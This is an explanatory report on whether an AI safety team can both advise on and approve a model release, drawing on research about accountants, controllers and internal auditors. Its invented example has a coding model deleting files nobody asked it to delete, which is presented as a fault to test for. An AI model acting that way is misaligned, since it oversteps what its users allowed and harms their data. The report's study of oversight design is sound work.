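# Can an AI safety team both advise on a model release and approve it? Evidence from accountants and internal auditors

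## The two roles and what independence means

A project accountant tracks the finances of a single project, such as a new building or a software system, and works beside the people who run it. *Project accountant*, a career profile from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), describes the job as a "dual role". The accountant is a gatekeeper when reporting the project's financial position, and an advisor when helping the project team understand the financial consequences of its decisions.

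The two roles can conflict. A project accountant may also help to write the financial part of the business case, the document that argues for funding the project. Suppose an accountant estimates in January that a project will cost £2 million, and by June the bills suggest it will cost £3 million. The same accountant then has to tell senior managers, in the June report, that the January estimate was wrong.

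Safety teams at AI companies often have two roles. They help the people building a model make it safer, and later they test or judge the same model before the company releases it. Whether one team can do both well is a fairly new question for AI companies. Accountants and auditors have faced this question for much longer, and researchers have studied how holding both roles affects their judgement.

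Internal auditors are perhaps the closest comparison. They check how well their own organisation manages its risks, usually as its employees, and report to its managers and board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, includes both checking and advising in its definition of internal auditing. Its *Glossary Comparison* (2024) gives the current wording as "an independent, objective assurance and advisory service". The 2017 wording had "consulting" instead of "advisory", and the IIA treats the two words as synonyms. Many auditors find the combination of roles awkward. Salah (2025), the head of an audit department in Riyadh, writes in *On the Frontlines* that the profession expects its members to be watchdog and consultant at once. Salah calls the result a "built-in cognitive disconnect", a phrase from Rainer Lenz, another writer on auditing.

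It is easy to find an AI safety team that both advises on a model and tests it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Safeguards team that works with the staff who train a model on fixes for harmful outputs and also tests each new model before release, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Anthropic's *Product Policy Manager, Frontier Risk*, a job description for the same team, assigns one person to review a product's risks before launch, work with product and engineering teams to reduce them, and contribute to reports for senior leadership. Reviewing a product to inform a launch is different from deciding to launch it, but the term "safety review" tends to obscure the difference.

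### Advising, reporting, giving assurance and approving

A release involves four separate acts, and an invented example shows who does each. A company wants to release a coding model that can run commands on a customer's computer. In March, a safety engineer gives the model 200 test tasks and finds that in six of them it deletes files nobody asked it to delete. She suggests adding more training examples in which the model asks before deleting anything, and a filter that pauses every delete command. She is advising, because her suggestions are meant to help the builders, who decide whether to take them.

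In May, after both changes are made, the engineer reruns the 200 tasks and writes to the head of engineering that the model deleted nothing it should not have. She is now reporting, which means telling someone who was not there what she found.

The company also has a written standard of fewer than one unrequested deletion in every 1,000 tasks. A reviewer from another department checks the May results against this standard on behalf of the board. The engineer reported the results accurately, but they are not enough to show that the model meets the standard. A model that deleted files in one task out of every 100, ten times the permitted rate, would still have about a 13 per cent chance of completing 200 independent tasks without a deletion (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need around 3,000 tasks without a deletion.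 The reviewer therefore tells the board that nobody has yet shown that the model meets the standard, and declines to give assurance that it does. This is assurance work, which means assessing for a third party, such as a board, whether something is as claimed.

Finally, a vice president reads both documents and decides whether to release the model. This step is approving, and the decision and its record together are the release sign-off. If the vice president decides that the release must wait for a larger test, the model is under a hold. If the chief executive releases it anyway, that is an override.

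AI companies already have terms for part of this. Google's *AI Responsibility 2024 Update* distinguishes "development" evaluations from "assurance" evaluations, which apply at different points in a model's life. The engineer's tests in March are development evaluations. The problem in the example starts when someone treats her rerun of the same tasks in May as if it were an assurance evaluation.

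In this report, a gatekeeper is anyone whose report or approval a project needs before it can go ahead. The definition includes reports because ACCA's gatekeeper mostly cannot stop a project. Project accountants do approve expenses, but that gives them much less power than approving the project itself. Their report can still hold up a project if the person with the power to approve it will not do so without the report. An advisor helps the builders improve the project and has no say over whether it goes ahead. A person or team has a dual role when it advises the builders and also reports on the project, judges it or approves it.

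Internal auditors normally do not approve the decisions they advise on. The IIA's definition of advisory services rules out taking on management's responsibilities, and its practice guide *Independence and Objectivity* (2011) says that auditors who advise should stay out of decisions. The dual role that auditors debate therefore combines advice with assurance. A safety team that helps fix a model and can also veto its release goes further, because it combines advice with approval.

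### Independence and objectivity

Independence is a property of someone's position and objectivity is a property of their judgement, though people use the two words interchangeably. The IIA defines independence as freedom from conditions that may impair unbiased work. An outsider could look up most of those conditions, such as who can dismiss the chief auditor, who sets the audit budget and who decides what the auditors may examine. The most important is usually the reporting line, meaning the person or body to whom someone answers for their work, pay and promotion. The IIA calls objectivity "an unbiased mental attitude", which in practice means reaching the conclusion that the evidence supports. An outsider can't tell from an organisation chart whether someone has that attitude, and the 2011 practice guide accordingly treats independence as easier to measure and protect.

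Independence and objectivity can each exist without the other. The reviewer in the invented release would be independent if she answered only to the board and earned a fixed salary that no product manager could change. But she would not be objective if she had decided years ago that no model should ever run commands on a customer's machine, because she would then reject the release as readily after 3,000 clean tasks as after 200.

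Suppose a safety engineer's promotion depends on the head of product. At some risk to his career, he writes that 200 tasks are too few, but the head of product cuts the paragraph before the document reaches the board. The engineer was objective, but the board never saw his judgement. Chartered IIA's *Independence and Objectivity*, guidance from the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, says that independence alone does not make a judgement unbiased, and that an objective auditor without independence may not be able to work free of interference. Independence protects a judgement both while someone is forming it and on its way to the people who need it.

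An audit team's position in a company can affect its objectivity. The 2011 practice guide describes an audit team inside the controller's department, which keeps the company's accounts, with the chief auditor reporting to the controller. Such a team will find it very hard to evaluate neighbouring offices objectively when they all report to the same chief financial officer. A weak position is therefore a fair reason to look more closely at a team's judgement, though it does not prove that the judgement is biased.

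Distance from the people who build a model is not the same as independence. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google arranged to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and closer to its lobbying and public policy work. The move would put the team further from the developers, but people inside the company worried that the team would become less independent. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also lists loss of access among the fears.

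An independent position does not ensure independent judgement when people review their own advice. The company in the example could move its safety engineer out of the product division and have her answer to the board, so that her pay no longer depended on the release, but she would still be judging a filter she had suggested.

### Four threats to objectivity

The IIA's practice guide lists nine threats to objectivity, four of which apply most directly to a team that advises on a release and later judges it.

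Self-review means judging work that one helped to design or recommended. In one of the guide's examples, an auditor recommends changes to a process and later audits the changed process, by which time the auditor may be less alert to its faults. This can happen without any dishonesty. In the invented release, the engineer reran the 200 tasks that had prompted her fix, which are the tasks on which the fix is most likely to look good. Someone with no part in the fix would probably have asked for new tasks.

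Pressure from colleagues, which the guide calls social pressure, makes people reluctant to oppose a view that everyone around them holds. It can also make auditors feel that they have to find something serious when their managers expect that from every audit.

A personal stake is a financial interest in the verdict. The auditor may own stock options that would lose value after a bad finding, or the manager under review may later decide the auditor's salary. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) warn against basing auditors' pay mainly on the opinion of the managers they review, or on the revenue growth of the activity they audit. A safety engineer who owns shares in her employer has this kind of stake in any release that could change the company's value.

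Familiarity comes from a long working relationship and may make an auditor too sympathetic. It may also lead the auditor to prejudge people based on past problems, or on a long period without any, and stop assessing them afresh.

The guide also has an entry on cognitive bias, which can arise even where no money, friendship or past work is involved. People interpret information according to the role they are playing. Someone with a critical audit perspective may overlook good news, and someone in a helping role may discount bad news. If that is right, an engineer who spends the spring as a helper may read the May results more favourably than she would have as an inspector, even where they concern a part of the model she never worked on.

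### Why combine the roles, and why keep them apart

The best argument for combining the roles is that the adviser already knows the project. After three months with the builders, the safety engineer knows which training examples they wrote in a hurry. She also knows that the filter catches delete commands but misses a command that overwrites a file with an empty one. A reviewer who arrives in May and has two weeks to work through a folder of documents may never think to ask about overwriting. Someone who has worked inside a project tends to know where to look, and so can base a judgement on better evidence.

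Timing also matters. FM magazine's *How accounting can empower better project management* advises management accountants to work with a project manager early on, because they can do more good that way than by acting as gatekeepers at the end. The same reasoning applies to the invented release. In March, fixing the deletion problem takes some training examples and a filter. If nobody finds it until the week of the launch, fixing it means delaying the launch, and many more people have a reason to call it minor.

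Trust also matters, because builders will probably tell a helpful colleague about a weakness that they would not volunteer to an inspector. An advisor can also carry information between groups that misunderstand each other. Project Accounting Australia's *Why your finance team might cut your project budget*, a training firm's article, describes the project accountant as a translator between the project and the finance department. According to the IIA's 2011 guide, advising need not compromise an auditor's objectivity, particularly if the auditor leaves the decisions to others. Despite his unease, Salah thinks that internal auditing cannot give up either role and should not try to.

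The case against combining the roles starts from the same closeness. Salah argues that the more advisory work auditors do, the harder it becomes for them to be objective about the same matters afterwards. *Internal audit quality and resistance to pressure* argues that auditors who both check managers and provide them with a service may become more willing to go along with what the managers want, and that this may affect what they report. The IIA's guide describes auditors who help staff to assess their own controls, in sessions where the staff speak candidly about weaknesses. This candour informs the auditors, but it can also give them a reason to go easy, because they may feel that a harsh report betrays the staff and worry that nobody will speak so freely next time.

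Holding both roles can make someone look biased even when their judgement is sound. The IIA's current standards require auditors to disclose any impairment of their objectivity "in fact or appearance". A board member who learns that the engineer vouching for the filter also proposed it has good reason to give her opinion less weight, and cannot easily tell from outside whether that is fair. Salah observes that some managers prefer an audit department that is "business friendly" and less demanding. If those managers influence its budget, advising may also gradually displace checking.

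Both arguments can be true of the same person, who may know the most about a problem and still not judge it impartially. The safety engineer may be the only employee who knows about the overwriting gap and also the one least inclined to call it serious. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how much of her knowledge she can pass on. If she can describe the gap in a paragraph and a reviewer can test it in a day, the company loses little by letting someone else judge. But some of what she knows may be harder to write down, such as a sense that the model behaves oddly on long tasks, and the company then loses more by separating the roles.

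It also matters which tasks the company combines. The engineer's knowledge of the model is a strong reason for her to write the report on it, but a weaker reason for her to sign the release, because the vice president can read her report. Letting her approve the release as well as advise on it mainly gives her more power. Builders may take her suggestions more seriously if she can later hold the release, but they may also hesitate to tell her where the model is weak.

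## Accountants inside a project or business unit

Few researchers have studied project accountants directly, so there is little evidence on how well they manage the dual role that ACCA describes. The closest group that researchers have studied in larger numbers is business unit controllers. A large company often divides itself into business units, such as a soft drinks unit and an ice cream unit, each with its own manager and profit target. The controller is the unit's senior accountant, who helps the manager make decisions and reports on the unit to headquarters. *The influence of management accountants on managerial decisions*, which draws on a survey of 119 Dutch controllers, describes them as having "divided loyalties" because they owe loyalty to both the unit's manager and the company's head accountant.

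A controller may work beside the same manager for years, so familiarity and pressure have more time to build than they do for a project accountant, whose team breaks up when the project ends. An AI safety team that works with the same builders on one model after another is probably more like a controller in this respect. Controllers mostly report on a unit and seldom make the final decision on its plans, so research on them mainly concerns people who combine advice with reporting and is weaker evidence about people who combine advice with approval.

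### Four ways to arrange a controller's job

In *Controller involvement in management* (1982), the management scholar Vijay Sathe studied how far controllers should take part in running the units they report on. Researchers still start from this book. Sathe described four arrangements, which *Why Controllers Compromise on their Fiduciary Duties* (Eskenazi, Hartmann and Rietdijk, 2016) summarises. An "involved" controller puts helping the unit's manager first, while an "independent" controller puts the duty to headquarters first. A company can also "split" the job between two people, or have one "strong" controller who does both parts well.

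Suppose the manager of an ice cream unit wants to build a £5 million factory, based on a sales forecast that is far too high. An involved controller sees the first draft of the plan and can correct the forecast before anyone relies on it. *Influence of governance regime on controller roles* (Steens, de Bont and Roozen, 2020) traces this argument to Sathe, who thought that controllers who take part in decisions can prevent problems. The risk is that the controller may begin to defend the manager's interests. After working on the factory plan for three months, the controller may find it hard to tell headquarters that the sales figures are still doubtful.

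A controller who is independent of the business unit has less reason to protect its plan but may not see the plan until it is finished. Unit managers, like the builders of an AI model, tend to be less open with an inspector, so the controller has to check results after the unit has already spent money, for example by paying for half of a new factory.

Splitting the job between an accountant who advises the unit and one who only reports on it might not avoid both problems. Sathe thought that controllers need at least some involvement with a unit's managers to control anything effectively. If he was right, the accountant who only reports starts at a disadvantage. When the advising accountant knows that a forecast is too high, what headquarters learns would depend on what that accountant passes on to the one who reports.

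Sathe preferred the strong controller, but strong controllers are hard to find. In *Finance*, a business school magazine article on controllers, Hartmann (2014) complains that this kind of advice tells controllers to balance involvement and independence but neglects that they are human. Many boards still seem to want strong controllers. In an experiment by Steens and colleagues, 73 supervisory board members, whose job is to oversee a company's managers, preferred "all-round" controllers, who do both parts of the job. They did so whether the company operated under strict governance rules or looser principles. Their preference matters because boards rely on what controllers report, but it does not show that all-round controllers report more accurately.

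### Strengthening the duty to headquarters

If a controller has grown too close to the unit's manager, the company can strengthen the controller's accountability to headquarters. It can announce that accurate reporting comes before helping the manager, and judge the controller accordingly. Maas and Matějka (2009), in *Balancing the dual responsibilities of business unit controllers*, note that earlier research supported this remedy as a way to improve both financial reports and internal controls, but they suspected that it had a side effect.

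They first interviewed people in the field, then used those interviews and earlier research to work out what the side effect might be. They argued that a controller who hears more about the duty to headquarters will experience more role conflict (facing demands that can't all be met together) and more role ambiguity (being unsure what the job requires). They argued that both can make a controller more tolerant of misreporting.

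Maas and Matějka then tested the argument with a survey of 134 business unit controllers. Controllers whose companies put more emphasis on the duty to headquarters did report more role conflict and role ambiguity. Both were related to misreporting of data in the business unit.

This is less surprising if headquarters can gain some of the controller's loyalty without the unit's manager demanding any less. Suppose headquarters tells the ice cream controller to report any fall in expected sales within a week. The unit's manager, who works in the next office and still needs help with the factory plan, asks the controller to wait a month because sales may recover. The controller now has two conflicting demands and may look for a compromise, such as a forecast that is slightly too high but defensible, and can tell each side that it got most of what it wanted.

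The survey cannot show that the stronger duty caused the misreporting, because Maas and Matějka only observed companies as they were. Headquarters may have stressed accurate reporting because it already distrusted a unit's figures. Matejka (2002), in *Management accounting in organizational design*, found some evidence that companies behave this way in a survey of 308 managers and controllers from seven international companies based in the Netherlands. Where more of a unit manager's bonus depended on financial targets, the controller tended to have less freedom from headquarters, though the relationship was weaker than others in the study. Matejka had predicted this because such bonuses give managers a reason to manipulate the accounts. If headquarters tightens its control where managers have the most reason to manipulate the accounts, a strong duty to headquarters and a high rate of misreporting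 will appear together even if the duty somewhat reduces misreporting.

The controllers also supplied both of the measures being compared. A controller who is unhappy at work may describe the job as full of conflict and the unit's figures as unreliable, so the link between the two may come partly from mood. A study that followed controllers before and after their companies changed the emphasis would address some of these problems.

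Even if both links are causal, the remedy could be worth using. If a stronger duty to headquarters directly prevented ten cases of misreporting a year in a company, and the conflict it created caused four, the company would have six fewer cases. A researcher would still find that the duty goes with conflict and that conflict goes with misreporting. An earlier study by Indjejikian and Matějka (2006) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. According to Eskenazi and colleagues, it found more slack, meaning padding in budgets and targets, where companies emphasised the controller's duty to the unit. Padding is different from misreporting, but it would be rash to conclude from the 2009 survey that companies should leave unit managers in charge of their controllers.

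The survey does cast doubt on the assumption that a stronger duty to headquarters has no drawbacks. A company creates the same conflict if it tells its safety engineers that their first duty is to the board but still judges them by how quickly they help product teams. Both the engineers and the product managers would need to know which duty takes priority when the engineers can't meet both.

### Experiments on pressure from managers

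Researchers can learn more about cause from an experiment, where they choose how controllers' situations differ. *Why Business Unit Controllers Create Budget Slack* (Hartmann and Maas, 2010) reports an experiment in which 136 management accountants played a controller in an invented company. It concerned budget slack, which managers like because an easy target protects their bonus.

The accountants read a story about a business unit's controller and judged how likely he was to write a false budget. Hartmann later published much of the story. The unit is about to miss its target for 2004. Its manager and controller both believe that it can earn a 13.5 per cent return on investment in 2005, but the manager asks the controller to propose a target of 11 per cent, partly because the unit's managers would otherwise risk losing their bonus for a second year. The controller can only get to 11 per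 cent by using unrealistically low sales estimates and unrealistically high cost estimates, and the chance that headquarters will find out is negligible. The unit has €100 million invested, so the lower target would hide €2.5 million of expected profit.

Hartmann and Maas varied how much Simons had taken part in the unit's strategic decisions and how hard van Dinkel pressed him. They also used a questionnaire to measure each accountant's Machiavellianism, a personality trait that psychologists usually describe as a readiness to manipulate others for one's own advantage. Involvement in decisions made accountants who scored high on this trait more likely to give in to the manager's pressure, and those who scored low less likely to.

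The second result is more interesting because, under the usual argument against the dual role, involvement should weaken everyone's resistance somewhat. One possible explanation is that accountants with stronger scruples feel responsible for a plan they helped make and therefore want its numbers to be right, but the experiment did not test this. *Why business unit controllers bias accounting figures*, an earlier version of the study, concludes more generally that involvement and pressure are neither necessary nor sufficient for a controller to distort the figures.

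An average can therefore be misleading. If half of a company's controllers become more pliable when they are involved and the other half become less so, a comparison of involved and uninvolved controllers may show no difference, even though involvement has affected nearly all of them. The company also can't easily use the finding to choose its controllers, because Machiavellian candidates are the ones most likely to work out which answers to give on the questionnaire.

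Unlike real controllers, the accountants did not have to keep working with a manager who was grateful or angry about their decision on the 11 per cent target. They were also predicting what Simons would do, which may make it easier to admit to a temptation but is only indirect evidence of what they would do themselves. Hartmann summarises the results more simply, saying that involvement, pressure and personality together made controllers more likely to comply. That describes the high scorers but leaves out the people whom involvement made more resistant.

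Eskenazi and colleagues looked at a different trait, sensitivity to other people's emotions. They recruited 29 working controllers, with an average of almost nine years' experience, from professional courses at two Dutch universities. Each controller read six short stories in which a manager presses a controller to break the rules, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to go along with it. In three stories the manager has a personal motive. One of these managers, Jim, will lose his bonus because of a production problem in December, is having a difficult time at home, and wants to release money from a reserve to improve the year's result. In the other three the manager wants something for the organisation. David, for example, asks for inflated cost estimates so that innovation projects he believes in will survive the cuts he expects from headquarters.

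One to five weeks later, the controllers watched video clips of actors' faces in a laboratory for about 19 minutes while electrodes on their scalps recorded electrical activity in the brain (electroencephalography, or EEG). When people move, or watch someone else move, a certain rhythm over the parts of the brain that control movement becomes weaker. Eskenazi and colleagues compared this rhythm when the controllers watched emotional faces and when they watched moving shapes. They took a larger drop for the faces as a sign that a person's brain more readily mirrors what other people feel.

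The average rating across all six stories was 3.33, a little below the middle of the scale, so the typical controller leaned towards refusing. Controllers with stronger mirroring were more willing to go along, and this link was clear in the stories about a personal motive, where the correlations between mirroring and compliance were 0.41, 0.30 and 0.41. Squaring these correlations shows that mirroring could account for between 9 and 17 per cent of the differences in compliance between controllers. In the stories about the organisation's interests, the correlations were 0.14, −0.16 and 0.34, which taken together were too weak to distinguish from chance. The difference between the two groups of stories was statistically significant (p = 0.039).

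With 29 people, these estimates are very imprecise. A correlation of 0.41 is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.68. The results for personal and organisational motives also differ less clearly than the averages suggest. The figure of 0.34 comes from a story in which the manager wants to make a sensible acquisition and is "absolutely furious" about a rule at headquarters, and it is higher than one of the figures for a personal motive. Perhaps the controllers were responding more to how strongly the manager felt than to what the feelings were about. Neuroscientists also disagree about how much mirroring of this kind explains. In this sample, mirroring correlated only weakly with two questionnaire measures of empathy, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

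Eskenazi and colleagues suggest that companies could consider such traits when they select and place controllers, but a study of 29 people is weak support for doing so. They claim more modestly that a company with sociable controllers may get less reliable reports. They also accept that the same sensitivity may make someone better at supporting a manager. If so, the people best suited to advising may tend to be less suited to gatekeeping, and Sathe's strong controllers will be rare.

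Every story in the EEG experiment put the controller under pressure from a manager, but none varied how much the controller had advised that manager. The results therefore concern who is vulnerable in a dual role, and don't show whether the role made anyone more vulnerable. The Splash experiment is better evidence on that question, and it found that the effect depended on the person.

### What projects gain from an involved controller

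The research so far concerns the risks of involvement. *Examining the collaboration of management accountants in project management* (Malagueño, Hoffmann and de Harlez, 2013) looked at whether involvement also has benefits. It is about the closest research there is to a study of project accountants. It surveyed project managers at 58 Swiss and German companies that ran large engineering and IT projects. The managers rated how closely accountants worked with their projects, including whether the accountants attended meetings, took part in decisions and received regular information.

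Where accountants were more closely involved, project managers reported better planning (a coefficient of 0.28) and more effort to manage risks (0.24). Both were associated with greater project success. After accounting for these and the other factors, Malagueño and colleagues found no significant direct link between accountants' involvement and success. Projects with closely involved accountants also relied more on performance indicators and were less flexible, but neither was related to success.

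Malagueño and colleagues' estimates do not support the claim in their abstract that accountants also help by improving the quality of reporting. The coefficient for reporting quality was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, though a sample of 58 could easily miss a modest effect and their measure of reporting quality was not very reliable. Still, on these figures, involved accountants were useful advisors on planning and risk management, but there is no sign that they were better at reporting, which is the gatekeeper's part of the job.

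The survey's measure of success makes it even less informative about gatekeeping. A company did well if a high percentage of its projects were completed, met their specifications, finished on time and stayed within budget. If a controller discovers in time that a project is hopeless and persuades the company to cancel it, the company saves money but its percentage of completed projects falls. By the same measure, a safety team that holds a dangerous model for two months has caused a delay. The figures also came from project managers, who have an interest in their projects appearing successful and whom controllers report on. The same managers described the accountants' involvement and the quality of the planning, so a manager who got on well with the accountant may have rated everything highly.

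*Controller involvement in a project management setting* (Malagueño, Gomez-Conde and colleagues, 2021), a later article by the same three researchers and a fourth, reached a similar conclusion from a survey of project leaders in German and Swiss firms. It found that controllers contributed to success through how projects were defined, organised and kept within their constraints, and above all through how uncertainty and risk were managed. The agreement is encouraging, but the answers again came from project leaders, so the main doubt about the first survey remains.

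Attendance at meetings is also an imperfect measure of an accountant's contribution. *The influence of management accountants on managerial decisions* separates involvement from influence, since a controller can attend every discussion without changing anything. The research literature calls this "pseudo-participation". An accountant in that position risks becoming too familiar with the team while bringing little benefit to the project.

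At one company, project controllers had influence over major projects. Before the 2013 survey, one of the three researchers spent two years studying the German subsidiary of a company that builds sorting and delivery systems for postal services. An engineer and an accountant, called the project controller, led each major project together. The project controller helped plan the project and took part in its daily work, but answered to the division's chief financial officer, not the project manager. The two leaders could veto each other's decisions and reported separately to the committee that oversaw the project. At certain stages, work could continue only if every committee member agreed.

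This project controller was both an advisor and a gatekeeper with a veto, which is closer to a safety team that can veto releases than anything else in the research on controllers. Malagueño and colleagues found broad support for the arrangement among the people who worked under it, though some parts of the company, usually those with less experience of managing projects, considered it slow and bureaucratic. The company also struggled to find enough accountants with the qualifications and maturity to deal with project managers as equals, which is also a difficulty with Sathe's strong controller. Because the researchers had no similar company without the veto for comparison, the case shows that such an arrangement can work day to day, but not that it produces better decisions.

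Unlike many AI developers, the company had built similar systems many times, and its contracts specified what each new one had to do, when it was due and what a delay would cost. A project controller who used the veto could point to a budget or a contract, and the project manager could check the figures. A written standard, like the one for file deletions in the invented release, would give a safety reviewer similar support, but only for the behaviour it covers.

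## Internal auditors who advise first and judge later

A business unit controller may advise a manager and report on that manager in the same week, which makes it hard to tell how the advising affects the reporting. Internal auditors more often advise first and judge later. For example, an auditor might help a purchasing department design its payment checks in the spring and audit those checks in the autumn. Researchers can then ask whether the auditor would have judged the checks differently if someone else had given the advice.

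Few experiments have tested whether internal auditors go easy on their own advice. The best-known ones test whether auditors favour whichever side they are working for. That is a separate bias, because an auditor can be loyal to an employer without having advised anyone, and can go easy on their own advice without feeling any loyalty.

### Auditors on either side of a sale

These experiments use the story of one company buying another. The purchase includes the seller's inventory, the goods in its warehouses, and some of it may be obsolete. Suppose the seller's accounts value a stock of phone parts at £4 million, but the phones are going out of production and the parts may fetch only £3 million. Writing the stock down means lowering its value in the accounts to £3 million. A write-down wouldn't change what the parts are worth, but the buyer would welcome it as a reason to offer less, and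 the seller would prefer to avoid it.

Brody and Lowe (2000), in *The New Role of the Internal Auditor*, asked whether internal auditors who consult see their task as giving managers objective feedback or as finding the solution that best suits the company. They compared the judgements of auditors whose company was the buyer with those of auditors whose company was the seller. The judgements depended on the company's role, and they concluded that internal auditors are likely to take the position that serves their employer.

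Ahlawat and Lowe followed this up in *An Examination of Internal Auditor Objectivity* (2004), with 66 practising members of the IIA who had a little over five years' experience on average. Of these, 35 worked in the audit departments of three companies, and 31 worked for the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, which also sell internal auditing to companies that outsource it. Yushita (湯下, 2026) describes the procedure in *内部監査人の独立性・客観性に関する実験研究と測定尺度の再検討*, a Japanese review of experiments on auditors' independence and objectivity.

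Ahlawat and Lowe randomly assigned each auditor to the buyer or the seller. The auditors read about the deal and learned that their employer or client was worried about how obsolete inventory might affect its bargaining position. They then marked how likely they thought an obsolescence problem was on a line from 0 to 100 per cent, and how likely they were to propose a write-down on a second line. Finally, they ranked nine items by how much each had mattered to their judgement.

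Whether auditors worked for the buyer or the seller strongly influenced these judgements, much more than whether they worked inside the company or for an outside firm. Because auditors were randomly assigned to buyers or sellers, the difference between the two groups is good evidence that the side itself changed their answers.

The first line, though, is about a fact, and helping the seller is no reason to judge that fact differently. The second is about what the auditor would do, and an auditor helping the seller might feel entitled to leave it to the buyer to bring up a write-down. A shift in the first answer is therefore more worrying, unless the auditors were marking what they would be prepared to say in the negotiation rather than what they believed.

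In a later experiment, Brody, Haynes and White (2014, *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity*) again asked how likely it was that inventory was obsolete, this time putting the question to both internal and external auditors. External auditors come from an outside firm and check a company's accounts for its shareholders. The internal auditors thought obsolescence more likely when they were consulting for the buyer than for the seller. The external auditors gave similar answers whichever side they were on.

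Auditors from outside firms may not be immune either. The 31 Big Four auditors in the 2004 experiment were outsiders, and they leaned towards their client much as the in-house auditors leaned towards their employer. They may have done so because Ahlawat and Lowe had asked them to act as internal auditors. Or reforms to auditing, whose effect Brody and colleagues set out to examine, may have made external auditors more careful by 2014. An experiment run after the reforms can't separate these explanations. Brody and colleagues also tested the two groups in separate experiments, and finding an effect in only one group is weaker evidence of a difference than comparing the groups directly.

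These results are also hard to read as bias in one direction, because the study had auditors for the buyer and the seller but no neutral group, and its story has no correct answer. If the buyer's auditors put the chance of obsolescence at 70 per cent and the seller's auditors put it at 50 per cent, at least one group must be wrong, but we couldn't tell whether the buyer's auditors were too pessimistic or the seller's too optimistic.

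More importantly for the dual role, the auditors in the sale gave their judgement while consulting. They were not reviewing anything they had recommended, and nobody outside the company was relying on them for assurance. Brody and colleagues warn that external auditors may be relying too heavily on internal auditors' work *if* the lack of objectivity that internal auditors show as consultants carries over to their assurance work. A company needs to know whether it does before letting its advisors judge.

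### Judging a fault in one's own advice

*Do Consulting Services Performed by Internal Auditors Influence Their Subsequent Assessments* (Gramling, Schneider and Bhaskar, 2018) is the closest test. It concerns controls, the checks meant to keep errors out of a company's accounts. For example, a company might require one employee to request a payment and another to approve it, but its software sometimes lets the same person do both. This is a control deficiency. It is a material weakness, the most serious grade, if there is a reasonable possibility that it would let a significant error in the accounts go uncaught. People may agree that a deficiency exists but disagree about its grade.

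Gramling and colleagues asked internal auditors whether an already identified deficiency was a material weakness. Auditors who had previously consulted were less likely than the others to say yes, but only when the deficiency was directly related to their consulting. This suggests that an auditor who had advised on a company's checks on payments would tend to be lenient about a fault in those checks, but would judge a fault in the payroll system much as other auditors would.

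Leniency confined to an auditor's own advice looks much more like self-review than like a habit of cooperating with managers. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality*, which is about external auditors, describes how such a habit might affect an audit. Consultants get repeat work by cooperating with the managers who hired them, and they might carry the habit into the audit. That habit, or simple gratitude towards the managers, should make an auditor lenient about every deficiency.

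A release decision at an AI company often depends on the same sort of grading. In the invented release, everyone can agree that the overwriting gap exists, but the company must still decide whether it is serious enough for a hold. The engineer who suggested the filter would be grading a gap in her own suggestion, and that is where Gramling and colleagues found leniency. Their result gives no particular reason to distrust her if she also graded the model's answers to medical questions, which she had never worked on.

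Gramling and colleagues claim only "some evidence" for this result. Their samples were relatively small, and a fairly high share of the auditors failed the manipulation checks, questions that test whether participants took in the facts that the researchers varied. We can't learn much about the effect of giving advice from auditors who forgot that they were supposed to have given it.

Small samples particularly weaken the finding that consulting made no difference to how auditors judged unrelated deficiencies. Suppose, for illustration, that consulting lowered the share of auditors who called an unrelated deficiency a material weakness from 60 to 40 per cent. An experiment with 20 auditors in each group would have only about one chance in four of detecting this. So the evidence that consulting makes auditors more lenient about related deficiencies is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't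 affect their judgment of unrelated ones.

Gramling and colleagues suggest that auditors who have done consulting work consider limiting the assurance they give on closely related matters. This is narrower than barring them from assurance altogether, and it fits the study's findings.

### Knowing about a fault and reporting it

An auditor can also recognise a fault is serious and keep quiet about it. *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (De Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam, 2009) studied this with 117 certified internal auditors in Australia, who averaged nearly 13 years' experience. Enterprise risk management is a company-wide system for spotting risks and deciding what to do about them.

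The auditors read about Tim, the chief internal auditor of a large construction firm called Alpha. One of Tim's staff finds a serious breakdown in the risk procedures for contract specifications. Company policy requires Tim to write a special report for the audit committee, the board members who oversee auditing. He could instead fix the procedures quietly. The external auditors are unlikely to notice the breakdown, because it isn't financial. It may also affect the performance assessments of the people involved. The participants rated how likely Tim was to report it, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 9 (highly likely).

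In one version, Tim had done little more than review how the company managed its main risks. In the other, he had championed the whole system, imposed some of its procedures and decided how the company should respond to particular risks. The average rating was 7.19 for the less involved Tim and 5.17 for the more involved one. (The paper's text swaps these figures in one place, but its table and conclusion both give the order used here.) Given the number of participants, the true difference is probably between 1.2 and 2.8 points, which is large on a nine-point scale. Whether Tim had a close relationship with the audit committee made no detectable difference.

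The ratings of the more involved Tim also varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.55 against 1.68. Some participants evidently thought he would own up, while others were sure he wouldn't. That would fit Hartmann and Maas's finding that involvement made some accountants more pliable and others less so, although the less involved Tim's ratings may have varied less because they were near the top of the scale.

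This effect is bigger and clearer than any other in this part of the literature, but it is not purely an effect of advice. The more involved Tim had made decisions that the IIA says internal auditors should leave to managers, so the breakdown was partly his own failure as a manager. The participants were less involved than this in their own jobs. On a scale where 1 meant no responsibility, 2 limited and 3 moderate, they rated their responsibility for coaching managers on risk at 2.66 and for deciding how to respond to risks at 1.89. An auditor who had only coached managers might find it easier to report the breakdown than Tim would. A safety team that helps decide what the builders do is more like Tim than one that only makes suggestions.

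Like Hartmann and Maas's accountants, the participants predicted what somebody else would do. The result therefore shows what experienced auditors expect of each other, and those expectations may be too cynical.

Tim and the auditors in the experiment by Gramling and colleagues may be going wrong for different reasons. Barr-Pulliam (2019), in *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality*, notes that researchers often explain self-review with a theory called escalation of commitment, which holds that people tend to stick with an earlier decision even as evidence builds that it was a bad one. An engineer who recommended a filter in March and sees it fail in May may look for reasons to treat the failure as a one-off, and sincerely believe them. De Zwaan and colleagues offer a more calculating reason for Tim's silence. He knows how bad the breakdown is, but admitting it could damage his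 reputation and his performance review.

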